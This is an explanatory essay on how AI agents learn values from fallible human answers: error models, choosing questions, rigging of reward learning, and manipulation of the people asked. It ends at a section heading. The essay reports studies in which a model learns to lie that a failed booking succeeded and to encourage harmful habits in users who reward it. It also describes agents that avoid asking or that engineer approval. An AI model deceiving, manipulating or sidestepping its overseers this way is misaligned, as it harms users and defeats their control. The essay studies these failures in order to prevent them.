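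Estimating beta can help even if the mistakes are not random. If Rob tested Alice on equal numbers of good and bad unfamiliar plans, he would find that she was right half the time. He would then treat her answers as coin tosses and stay at 50 per cent, which is correct, even though he would still misunderstand why she says no. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, estimating beta helped with short-sighted people but not with optimistic ones, and an agent that knew the exact bias often did much better.

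*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives less weight to answers that seem biased, and finds that this improves learning even when the bias detection is imperfect. It also warns that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) shows how valuable it would be to know which situations produce biased feedback, because an agent could then concentrate its questions there, although a real agent would have to identify those situations itself.

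A designer can also use several error models at once. Suppose Rob assigns some probability to Alice habitually rejecting unfamiliar plans and the rest to her making random mistakes. The table shows how likely he thinks a plan is to be good after she has rejected it several times.

| Rejections | Random mistakes only | 10% weight on the habit | 50% weight on the habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
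| 1 | 10% | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 9.2% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% |

Giving even a small weight to the habit keeps Rob from becoming almost certain, however often she says no. But some kinds of answer cannot distinguish between rival models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers cannot identify the hidden types of rater in a group from comparisons of two replies, and need rankings of three or more.

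Questions with known answers can distinguish the models more directly. Suppose Alice turned down three unfamiliar hotels, ended up staying in them anyway and loved them all. If she only made random mistakes, the chance that she would turn down all three would be one in a thousand. If she has the habit, it would be about 73 per cent. Rob's probability for the habit would rise from 10 to about 99 per cent, and if she rejected the next unfamiliar hotel, that would be only weak evidence that she would dislike it.

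The agent should also watch for answers that none of its models predicts. Freedman and colleagues advise a robot to fall back on some safe default behaviour if a person makes a choice that its model rules out. A model in which people make random mistakes rules out almost no answer, so a designer needs to decide how improbable a set of answers must be before the agent stops relying on its model. Suppose Rob thinks each of 20 unfamiliar plans is equally likely to be good or bad, and Alice rejects 18. If she made only random mistakes, she would reject at least that many about once in 5,000 times. She may have the habit, or his plans may be much worse than he thought. He should find out which before acting on her answers.

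## Choosing which questions to ask

An estimate of how often Alice errs covers only the questions she was tested on. If Rob chooses to ask her whatever he is most unsure about, he will tend to pick the questions she answers worst.

People have time for only so many questions, so designers usually want an agent to ask the ones that will teach it most, an approach called active learning. A common method is to ask where the agent is least certain. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agent reviews each attempt at a task and asks people only about the decisions it was least certain of.

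Rob can be unsure what Alice will say for two reasons. He may not know what she values, in which case her answer can teach him something, or he may doubt that she will answer well, in which case her answer is partly random. A method that chooses questions only by how unpredictable their answers are treats both doubts as reasons to ask.

### Information gain

Information gain separates the two doubts. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a yes has probability p, the entropy of the answer is

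-p log₂ p - (1-p) log₂ (1-p)

This is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question is then

H(answer) - E[H(answer | values)]

H(answer) is the entropy of Alice's answer as Rob sees it now. The subtracted term is the entropy that would remain if he knew her values, averaged over the values she might have. The difference is how much Rob expects her answer to reduce his uncertainty about her values.

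Suppose Rob thinks Alice is equally likely to care more about quiet or more about the view. If he offers her two identical rooms, she will pick one at random. Her choice has an entropy of 1 bit, but it would still have 1 bit if he knew her values, so he learns 0 bits about them from her choice.

Suppose he offers her a quiet room without a view or a noisy room with one, and she picks the room that suits her 95 per cent of the time. Her choice again has an entropy of 1 bit. If he knew her values, its entropy would be only 0.29 bits, so he learns about 0.71 bits about her values from her choice.

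Now suppose she has never stayed in rooms like these and picks the right one only 55 per cent of the time. The gain falls to about 0.007 bits, so Rob would need roughly a hundred such answers to learn as much as from one reliable answer. But if he still assumes she is right 95 per cent of the time, he expects to gain 0.71 bits, and after one answer he is 95 per cent confident of her values when he should be only 55 per cent confident.

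Asking then leaves him worse off than not asking. If we score his beliefs by the logarithm of the probability he gives to the truth, asking lowers his score by about 0.99 bits on average, because he is badly wrong 45 per cent of the time. Since he assumes she is right 95 per cent of the time, asking would improve his score only if she were actually right more than about 78 per cent of the time.

Bits also differ in how much they improve a decision. If Alice never errs, her answer about the hotel room gives unsure Rob 0.97 bits and confident Rob 0.47, about half as much, but it improves unsure Rob's decision by 8 and confident Rob's by only 0.5. When an agent knows which decision it faces, it should score questions by the value of information. Information gain is more useful when the agent is learning for many decisions it cannot yet list.

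### Questions that are too close to call

Before information gain became common in this work, volume removal was a popular way to choose questions. The agent starts with a weight on each possible set of values. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a person with those values would give that answer. It picks the question it expects to remove the most weight.

For a question with two options, the expected share of weight removed is

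1 - P(A)² - P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the agent's probabilities for the two answers. This is highest, at one half, when the answers are equally likely, and it makes no difference why they are. The identical rooms therefore score one half, as high as any question can. A question that Alice would answer without error, but where Rob thinks one answer is 70 per cent likely, scores only 0.42. Volume removal prefers the identical rooms, although they would teach him nothing and the other question would give him 0.88 bits.

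Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options is always among the best as measured by volume removal. They explain that the measure has worked in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a lower-scoring one, which may be more informative.

Questions about nearly equal options cause similar trouble. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that is learning how fast its owner likes to merge, between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To split the range in half, the car asks whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1. Another machine might be able to answer, but she cannot tell the two speeds apart.

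Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in experiments with people. Fifteen participants used simulations of a car and of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features that mattered to them, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions that asked them to compare pairs of movements. Each method produced 15 of the questions, which were mixed in random order, and participants did not know which method had produced each one.

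People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs people could not tell apart, and information gain avoided this problem. At the end of the two simulations, participants also preferred the behaviour the agent had learned from the information-gain questions.

In tests with simulated people, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four environments. It also produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Much of its advantage in easiness may therefore reflect volume removal's tendency to select hard questions.

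### When the hardest questions look easiest

Choosing questions by information gain avoids hard ones only if the agent knows which ones are hard. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of the person limits their method. They used the noisily rational model, in which a choice is hard when the options are nearly equal in value. This model describes a choice between two merging speeds well.

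This model describes the orange sky poorly. Suppose Rob thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 60 or -60 to Alice, and sets beta at 10. Under the model, she would answer wrongly only about once in 400 times because so much is at stake, and her answer would give him about 0.98 bits of information. If she is responding to the pictures instead, her answer gives him none.

This creates a selection effect. Rob is most unsure of Alice's values where he has seen the fewest similar cases, and she has often thought little about those cases herself. If he assumes that she is equally reliable everywhere, the novel questions will look the most informative. In this example, he assumes that she is 95 per cent reliable on every question, but her true reliability falls on novel ones.

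| Kind of question | Rob's confidence beforehand | Her true reliability | Gain Rob expects | Gain if he knew her reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 95% | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Somewhat new | 75% | 80% | 0.56 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Unprecedented | 50% | 55% | 0.71 bits | 0.007 bits |

Rob ranks the questions in the reverse of the right order. He asks the unprecedented question first, and because he takes the answer at face value, he considers the matter nearly settled.

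Rob can be misled even if he has an accurate estimate of Alice's average reliability. Suppose there are 1,000 questions he could ask, and Alice is 95 per cent reliable on 900 of them and 55 per cent reliable on the other 100. A designer who tests her on a random sample will correctly find that she is right about 91 per cent of the time. But if Rob then asks the 50 questions that look most informative, they may all come from the 100 on which she is less reliable.

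Novelty does not always make people unreliable. Alice may never have seen a hotel with a swimming pool on the roof and still know at once that she wants to stay there. The effect depends on how strongly Rob's ignorance correlates with hers, which a designer has to measure.

### Evidence from real annotators

Most research on active learning with unreliable people simulates their answers. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers from workers hired online, who sorted 3,000 news articles by topic, 3,000 consumer complaints by product and 3,000 film plots by genre. Nine or ten people labelled each set, and they could decline to answer. On average, they were right about 74, 79 and 56 per cent of the time, respectively. The study tests eight ways of choosing which texts to ask about, using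 the workers' answers to train a text classifier.

Their counts of correct answers allow a rough test of the selection effect. The table compares texts picked at random with texts whose labels the classifier was least sure of. A randomly chosen worker answered in both cases.

| | Correct answers, random texts | Correct answers, least certain texts |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
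| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

The gaps are modest, and chance could explain some of them, but all three are in the direction expected from the selection effect. The texts that confused the classifier seem to have confused people too. On the news articles, choosing the texts the classifier was least certain about also produced a poor classifier, especially when there was more money to spend on answers.

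No method was best on all three sets. Methods that asked several people about the same text tended to do better than methods that looked for the single best person to ask. One of the methods that asked several people labeled only about four texts per round, compared with about 20 for random selection, but around three quarters of its final labels were correct. It did best on the film plots, where individual workers were least reliable.

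Asking more people did not help with every text. All the workers mislabelled 89 of the news articles. One of these articles reported that currency traders were gloomy about the dollar. Nine workers labelled it business and one labelled it sports, but the official label was world news. There is a good case for business, and Totakura and colleagues call the mistake understandable.

### Learning from proposals that people refuse

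An agent can also learn how hard people find its proposals. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of her code because she dislikes it, or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include both reasons in their model of how people respond. In the notation used here, the probability that she accepts is

1 / (1 + exp(-(V - ρ × g(d)) / β))

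V is the value Alice would gain from the proposal, and d is how much it differs from what she has now. The burden of evaluating the proposal, g(d), grows with d, and ρ is how much that burden affects her. Unlike the noisily rational model, this model can represent her habit of rejecting good plans that are unlike anything she knows.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one she will probably refuse. A tiny change takes almost no effort to check, so her answer hardly depends on ρ. She will refuse an enormous change almost whatever ρ is. The most informative distance lies in between, but beyond the point where she is equally likely to accept or refuse. Her answer is least predictable at that point, so going slightly further makes it only a little more predictable while making it depend more on ρ.

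In one of the paper's examples, V equals d, the burden is d squared, ρ is 0.5 and β is 1. She is equally likely to accept or refuse a proposal at a distance of 2. The most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where she accepts only about 17 per cent of the time. It is roughly three times as informative about ρ as the proposal at 2. An agent that always proposes what people are likely to accept will therefore be slow to learn what they can evaluate.

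The researchers tested an agent that plans two proposals ahead and accounts for what it would learn from each response. In one task, the agent had up to five proposals to guide a simulated user to the end of the path the user preferred out of four. When evaluation took a lot of effort, the agent succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs, compared with 21.5 per cent for the best method that looked only one step ahead. When evaluation took less effort, the agent had no advantage.

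A smaller task showed that the benefit came from planning to learn from the first response. The agent succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time, against 55.5 per cent for one that looked equally far ahead but did not plan to learn in this way.

All the users in these tests were simulated, and they responded exactly as the model predicts people will. The model also assumes that difficulty always makes people more likely to refuse, but the reviewers studied by Wen and colleagues accepted polished wrong answers. If Alice approves whatever she cannot follow, Rob will conclude that she finds his plans easy to evaluate.

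It is also risky to propose something mainly to see whether someone refuses, because they might accept. In the example above, that would happen about one time in six. Rob can safely test Alice's limits with an ambitious travel itinerary that she can cancel, but he should not test them with a permanent change to the sky.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when several people could answer a question, someone who makes more mistakes can be more informative. Suppose Rob knows that one café is better than another, but not whether the difference is worth 1 or 10. A person who never errs will choose the better café either way, so her answer gives him 0 bits of information. A noisily rational person with a beta of 5 will choose it 55 per cent of the time if the difference is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if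 it is 10, so her answer gives him about 0.1 bits.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 people of varying reliability who compared restaurants. An agent that chose whom to ask based on how much it expected to learn did better than one that always asked the most reliable person. The first agent began with reliable people to find out which features were good or bad, then asked less reliable people to find out how good or bad each feature was.

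This result assumes that people's mistakes follow the noisily rational formula, with a known, fixed beta for each person. Mistakes caused by confusion or a misleading picture provide no information about the size of a preference. A designer who cannot rule those out should probably keep asking the more reliable people and learn that size in some other way, such as by offering trade-offs.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent decide when to ask as well as whom. In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student who wants relevant papers. Each day it either makes a recommendation or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random, and one is highly accurate.

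Over 1,000 simulated days, the system that planned its questions earned more than systems that asked during a fixed early period and then stopped. When the system could choose when to ask but was assigned a random professor each time, it typically failed to find the best conference. In RLHF, the model usually can't choose its raters either.

The agent also needs to know how reliable each person is. Freedman and colleagues estimate this by giving everyone the same comparison and counting how often each person picks the worse option. This method requires someone to know, or at least assume, which option is worse.

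Their method also assumes that the people asked share the same values and differ only in accuracy. If that is false, a person with unusual values will look unreliable and the agent will stop asking her. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could follow seniority, education or cultural background, so that the agent rarely consults some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the agent distributes its questions.

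When Rob books for Alice alone, other people's answers matter only as evidence about her. He can ask a frequent traveller whether a street is noisy, but a traveller who is right about the street may still be wrong about how much Alice minds noise. When a plan affects everyone, leaving out the people who seem unreliable means that their values no longer count.

### What an answer costs

The most informative question may be a poor choice if it takes too long to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) score questions by the information they yield per second. They timed people judging whether words were positive or negative, then used simulated annotators based on human data to see how many questions a classifier needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy.

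| Task | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed by far the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. The best format could differ for value questions, where ranking four unfamiliar plans might take much longer and produce worse answers.

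An agent also needs to know when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its information gain, and prove that, in their model, the agent should stop as soon as no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Waiting for a better question does not help, because answers tend to be worth less as the agent learns more.

People can provide some evidence with no extra effort. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that an agent that can learn from both demonstrations and answers should start with the demonstrations. It can then aim its questions at whatever remains unclear. Rob should look at Alice's past bookings before he asks her anything.

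### Scoring questions by estimated reliability

A designer can reduce the selection effect by assigning each kind of question its own reliability and using it in the score. The following procedure does this for yes-or-no questions.

1. **Group the questions.** Familiar hotels, unfamiliar hotels and permanent changes to the world belong in different groups. A question unlike any that people have been tested on needs a group of its own.

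2. **Estimate reliability in each group.** Where right answers exist, count how often people give them. Where they do not, ask some questions twice. If people repeat a share a of their answers, and a is at least one half, the share they get right is at most (1 + √(2a - 1)) / 2. People who repeat 68 per cent of their answers can be right at most 80 per cent of the time.

3. **Allow for errors in the estimates.** Suppose people are really 70 per cent reliable on each of 20 questions, and the designer estimates each figure from 20 test answers. The highest estimate will be about 88 per cent on average, and an agent looking for reliable questions will choose that one. Moving each estimate towards the average for its group reduces this error. For an untested group, the agent should average over the possibilities. If reliability is equally likely to be 95 or 55 per cent, it should use 75 per cent,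 which gives a question with two equally likely answers a score of 0.19 bits.

4. **Calculate the score.** If the agent knows which decision it faces, it should work out how much the answer would improve that decision at the estimated reliability. Otherwise it can use information gain. In both cases it should subtract the cost of asking, in the same units.

5. **Try a lower reliability.** If a question falls from the top of the list to the bottom when reliability drops by ten points, the agent should prefer one whose score holds up, or test people on similar questions first.

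6. **Test the questions the agent chose.** The designer should repeat or check a share of the questions that the agent really asked, and compare the results with a random sample. If people do worse on the chosen questions, the estimates from step 2 are too high for them.

7. **Set aside important questions with low scores.** Rephrasing such a question or dividing it into parts may raise its score. Until then, the agent should record it as unanswered.

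The last step matters because an agent that follows only the other six will mostly ask questions that people can answer. Rob would ask Alice about room sizes and breakfast, and the question about the orange sky would stay near the bottom of his list. A low score means he should not rely on her answer, but it is not a reason to carry out the plan without one.

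## Keeping the agent from shaping the answers it receives

Rob chooses both what to ask Alice and how to present it, and the presentation can decide her answer. Suppose he thinks the orange-sky plan is equally likely to be good or bad for her. After a short, plain description, she would approve it 60 per cent of the time if it is good for her and 40 per cent of the time if it is bad. If he adds photographs of sunsets, those figures rise to 95 and 90 per cent. The photographs make a yes much more likely, but a yes should now raise his confidence in the plan only from 50 to 51 per cent, because she would probably approve the plan even if it were bad for her.

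Rob may have a reason to add the photographs even if he wants only what is good for Alice. If she errs even 2 per cent of the time and he is confident about a hotel room, he would rather book it outright than defer to her. If his designer makes him wait for her approval, he can get the same result by making sure she gives it. Alice still seems to be in charge, but her decision no longer affects what happens.

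An agent can also distort the answers it receives without slanting its questions. It may change what Alice values, for example if a year of Rob's bookings gives her a taste for expensive hotels. It may also influence her unintentionally, such as by always suggesting things similar to what she chose before. A designer can prevent slanted questions by having someone else write them, but that does little to prevent the other two kinds of influence.

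### When an agent can rig what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its main example, the agent is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if its goal is to become a banker and 1 if its goal is to become a doctor.

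Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It gets a reward of 10 if it asks its mother and 1 if it asks its father, so it asks its mother. It would still ask her if doing so reduced its reward by 1 whichever career was right, since 9 is more than 1. The child would give up reward to get an answer it could already predict, because that answer gives it an easier goal.

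Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed, and let E[R | h] be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable the process makes each one after h. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × E[R | h] is the same for every policy π

An agent then cannot push what it learns in a chosen direction on average, but it may still be able to interfere. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it wants its own side to lose. "White wins" has a 50 per cent chance of becoming the goal either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

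A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h)

where the sum runs over the ways, w, that the world might be. The world determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent can only gather evidence about which world it is in. Whether the child's process meets either condition depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Kind of process | What it can do by choosing a parent |
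|---|---|---|
| Its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" | Riggable | Pick its own goal |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Settle the goal whenever they would disagree |
| Its parents agree, but it does not know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Only find out the answer |

An agent with a riggable process may also refuse to ask. In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them so that it could keep treating banking as 50 per cent likely to be the right goal. It then chose banking, which it valued at 4.9. By the answer the parents would have given, banking was worth -0.1 and becoming a doctor would have been worth 0.9.

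Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. People could tell the agent to pursue whatever goal they would have written down and put in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what they would have written. Similarly, a designer could tell Rob to follow the answer Alice would have given to a stranger who read her a standard description, so that Rob gains nothing by influencing the answer she gives him.

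This protection requires designers to settle in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers then give up the chance to correct mistakes later, which is much of the reason for wanting an agent to defer. The envelope might also contain a mistake. And if Alice would form her view only while answering, what she "would have said" depends on the standard description, so whoever writes that description has a great deal of influence.

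### When the agent changes what people value

The envelope protects the agent's goal, but the agent may still change the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates sincerely. He hates the first one and rates it at -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after the second theory and 100 after the third, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

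Since Bob's ratings conflict, a designer has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Her view at the end | It gains even more, because her earlier objections do not count |
| Her view at the start | It may stop her from changing her mind |
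| The views she would have developed without the system | It cannot help her to improve on them |
| Her view at each moment, if the system leaves her views to develop as they would have without it | It can often do nothing at all |
| Her view now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One view that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one that is |
| Every view she could come to hold, with a veto for each | Some view will often object to anything but inaction |

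Acting on someone's initial view can even change him. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him working as one, however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that people would welcome. If the example involved piano lessons that a reluctant child came to love, rather than conspiracy theories, few people would object. A designer cannot distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone.

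Trying only to match what people already value is not a safe default either. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to changing circumstances while their assistants pull them back towards their recorded past. Let α be the strength of that pull and λ the speed at which the assistant updates its record. If circumstances change steadily, and we leave out chance and the influence of friends, a person trails behind them

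1 + α/λ

times as far as she would without the assistant. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, she is four times as far behind. If the assistant updates six times as fast, she is only 1.5 times as far behind. She may not notice, because in this model she trusts the assistant as long as it agrees with her. Nobody has measured α in real people, and the model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values. But it gives a plausible account of how an assistant with no wish to steer anyone could end up hearing its own records repeated back to it.

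### Why "do not manipulate" needs a standard

Armstrong argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that a rule against manipulation is much harder to state than it looks. ("Corrigible" here means roughly that an agent is helpful and keeps its user in control.) He imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family photographs before dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. There are too many albums to go through, so the valet's selection could determine who inherits what. Putting one grandnephew's best pictures on top is clearly manipulative, and a representative selection is clearly better. It is less clear what the valet should do if the billionaire claims to care only about kindness but the valet knows that he also values flattery.

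The problem gets harder if the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes one good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, health, or animals. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas, but each would lead him to choose a different charity.

Armstrong argues that banning particular methods of influence, such as lies and threats, is pointless if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, since it would get the same result by permitted means. The designer would have to judge influence by its outcome, comparing what the person now values with what he should have come to value. That requires a standard for his true values, which is what the agent was trying to learn by asking. Armstrong accepts that a range of acceptable outcomes might be enough, and that weaker safeguards are useful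 in practice.

Christiano, whose ideas prompted the post, replied that he would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said it wanted him to value something, he would object and it would stop. To hide its aim, it would have to tell an elaborate set of lies, which is a much more obvious failure. Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say he was helping his employer to write the best will he could. Another commenter described an AI that honestly presents the arguments for and against a value but overrates certain kinds of argument. Its user could question it at length, get honest answers and still reach the wrong conclusion.

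Asking the agent about its aims seems a good test for deliberate steering, if the agent answers truthfully. It does little about accidental influence, which matters more when people's answers are easily swayed.

### How easily answers move

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email seemed to have supported it. When the researchers asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

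People noticed reversals more often when they had given a stronger rating, but they still missed 31 per cent of those at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. The experiment did not test whether the new views lasted. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that in similar experiments people came to like the swapped option more, at least for a few seconds. If Rob misquotes Alice's earlier answers to her, she may well defend the misquotation, so his designer should let her see the original record.

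Flattery also changes people's judgements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Users of a flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than users of a less flattering one, were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, and rated the chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher. No group went without a chatbot, so the less flattering version may have caused part of the difference by making its users doubt themselves.

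*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. Its standard model was also measurably flattering, but after using it, people made more similar choices, and more accurate ones where there was a right answer. The convergence was weaker when the model flattered more. The information in the replies apparently had more effect than the flattery, though this might not hold for value questions, which facts do less to settle.

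Direct persuasion has larger effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, in which language models argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The leading models of the time moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations averaging nine minutes. In a follow-up with one model, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

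Covert persuasion in everyday use seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Forty per cent of the covert group never encountered the subject. Rob's situation is closer to the open conversation, because an agent that asks a value question has already raised the subject.

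Tracking opinions may not reveal all of an agent's influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the conversations that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most. Since approving a plan is an action, a designer should measure the agent's effect on approvals as well as on opinions.

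A shift of 21 points is more than enough to decide many votes, but it falls far short of an ability to convince anyone of anything, so banning crude methods is still worthwhile.

### Influence that makes an answer better

Some influence is needed for an answer to be worth having. A patient's consent to surgery means little if nobody has explained the risks, and Alice cannot judge the orange-sky plan until someone tells her about it. Suppose a full account would lead her to approve the plan 90 per cent of the time if it is good for her and 20 per cent of the time if it is bad. Her approval would then raise Rob's confidence that the plan is good for her from 50 to 82 per cent, compared with 51 per cent after the sunset photographs. The difference arises because the full account makes her approval depend more on whether the plan is good for her, while the photographs make her more likely to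 approve either way. Carroll and colleagues add that changing people is the purpose of a good tutor or therapist.

Information is also an effective way to steer people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models moved opinions by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence, and by 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A designer can check the claims, but true facts can still mislead if they are chosen selectively.

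Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that people should govern an AI system's influence on preferences instead of trying to eliminate it, since even asking a question can affect what someone prefers. They separate what the system does from how the interaction presents and frames options, which designers and institutions can control. They then propose five limits:

- The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values.
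- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not shift too far or too fast because of the system.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To apply the limit on preference shifts, a designer compares the preferences a user is likely to have when using the system to those the user would have under a baseline, such as no system or a human tutor. The difference must stay below one threshold at every step, and the sum of the differences across all steps must stay below another.

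Requiring her to endorse the result is weak by itself, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion, so the limits on shifts and false beliefs would have to prevent it. Kanwal and Tran leave open the thresholds, the baseline and how to measure preferences, and say that these choices involve values. For example, they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits addiction badly, because the person's existing preferences may be part of the harm. Armstrong's argument therefore still applies to their proposal, but the proposal would make designers state their standard openly, so that others could dispute it before the agent starts work.

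### Checks on the agent's influence

Someone other than the agent should word important questions. Rob can supply the facts, and a person or separate system with no stake in the answer can write the description. That writer needs checking too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that people describing their values in their own words often produce political slogans, and that whoever controls the framing can exploit these slogans. For a contested plan, a designer could ask a supporter and an opponent to each write a description.

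The agent also should not choose whom to ask or how often. The child in the career example got the answer it wanted without changing the wording of the question. Suppose Alice approves a bad plan 10 per cent of the time, independently each time she is asked. If Rob may ask up to ten times and stop at the first yes, he will get her approval 65 per cent of the time. The designer should fix the number of questions beforehand and count every answer.

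If many people can answer, the designer can show different descriptions to separate, randomly chosen groups. With 200 people in each of two groups, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points between their answers could easily be chance. If the gap is larger, the designer should report both results, because the average would depend on which descriptions were tested. Agreement between the groups is reassuring only if the descriptions are independent, because two descriptions that use the same sunset photographs could mislead both groups equally.

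The designer should also avoid rewarding the agent for winning approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for this. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them and behaved well with the rest, so an average score could hide the problem. Filtering out bad conversations during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't measure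 how common this would be in practice, but real ratings can create the same incentive.

Rob's reward should therefore not depend on whether Alice says yes. His designer could instead judge him by how things turn out for her, using a standard chosen before he starts, since he might also influence her later ratings. Even without a reward for a yes, a confident Rob would expect Alice to be better off if she approved the room. He would still have a motive to steer her, so he should not write the question.

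To detect accidental influence, a designer can withhold the agent from a random group and periodically ask everyone the same questions. This takes many people, since even with 2,566 respondents, Velez and colleagues could only just detect their covert chatbot's average effect, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. A designer with fewer users can have reviewers read a sample of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, lists warning signs such as confident moral verdicts and claims about what a user should value. Reviewers with this list would probably catch Rob telling Alice that she ought to want an orange sky, but they could not tell that he had chosen only the prettiest photographs without seeing the ones he left out.

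## Helping people answer questions they cannot answer unaided

Rob can sometimes replace a question Alice answers badly with others she answers well. She may not be able to tell whether a 200-page contract is fair, but she may be able to say whether she would accept each term once someone has found and explained it. He can also show her flaws she missed, let her hear both sides, or start with a small trial. Researchers have tested several of these aids on questions with known answers, because otherwise they could not count the mistakes.

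### Dividing a question into parts

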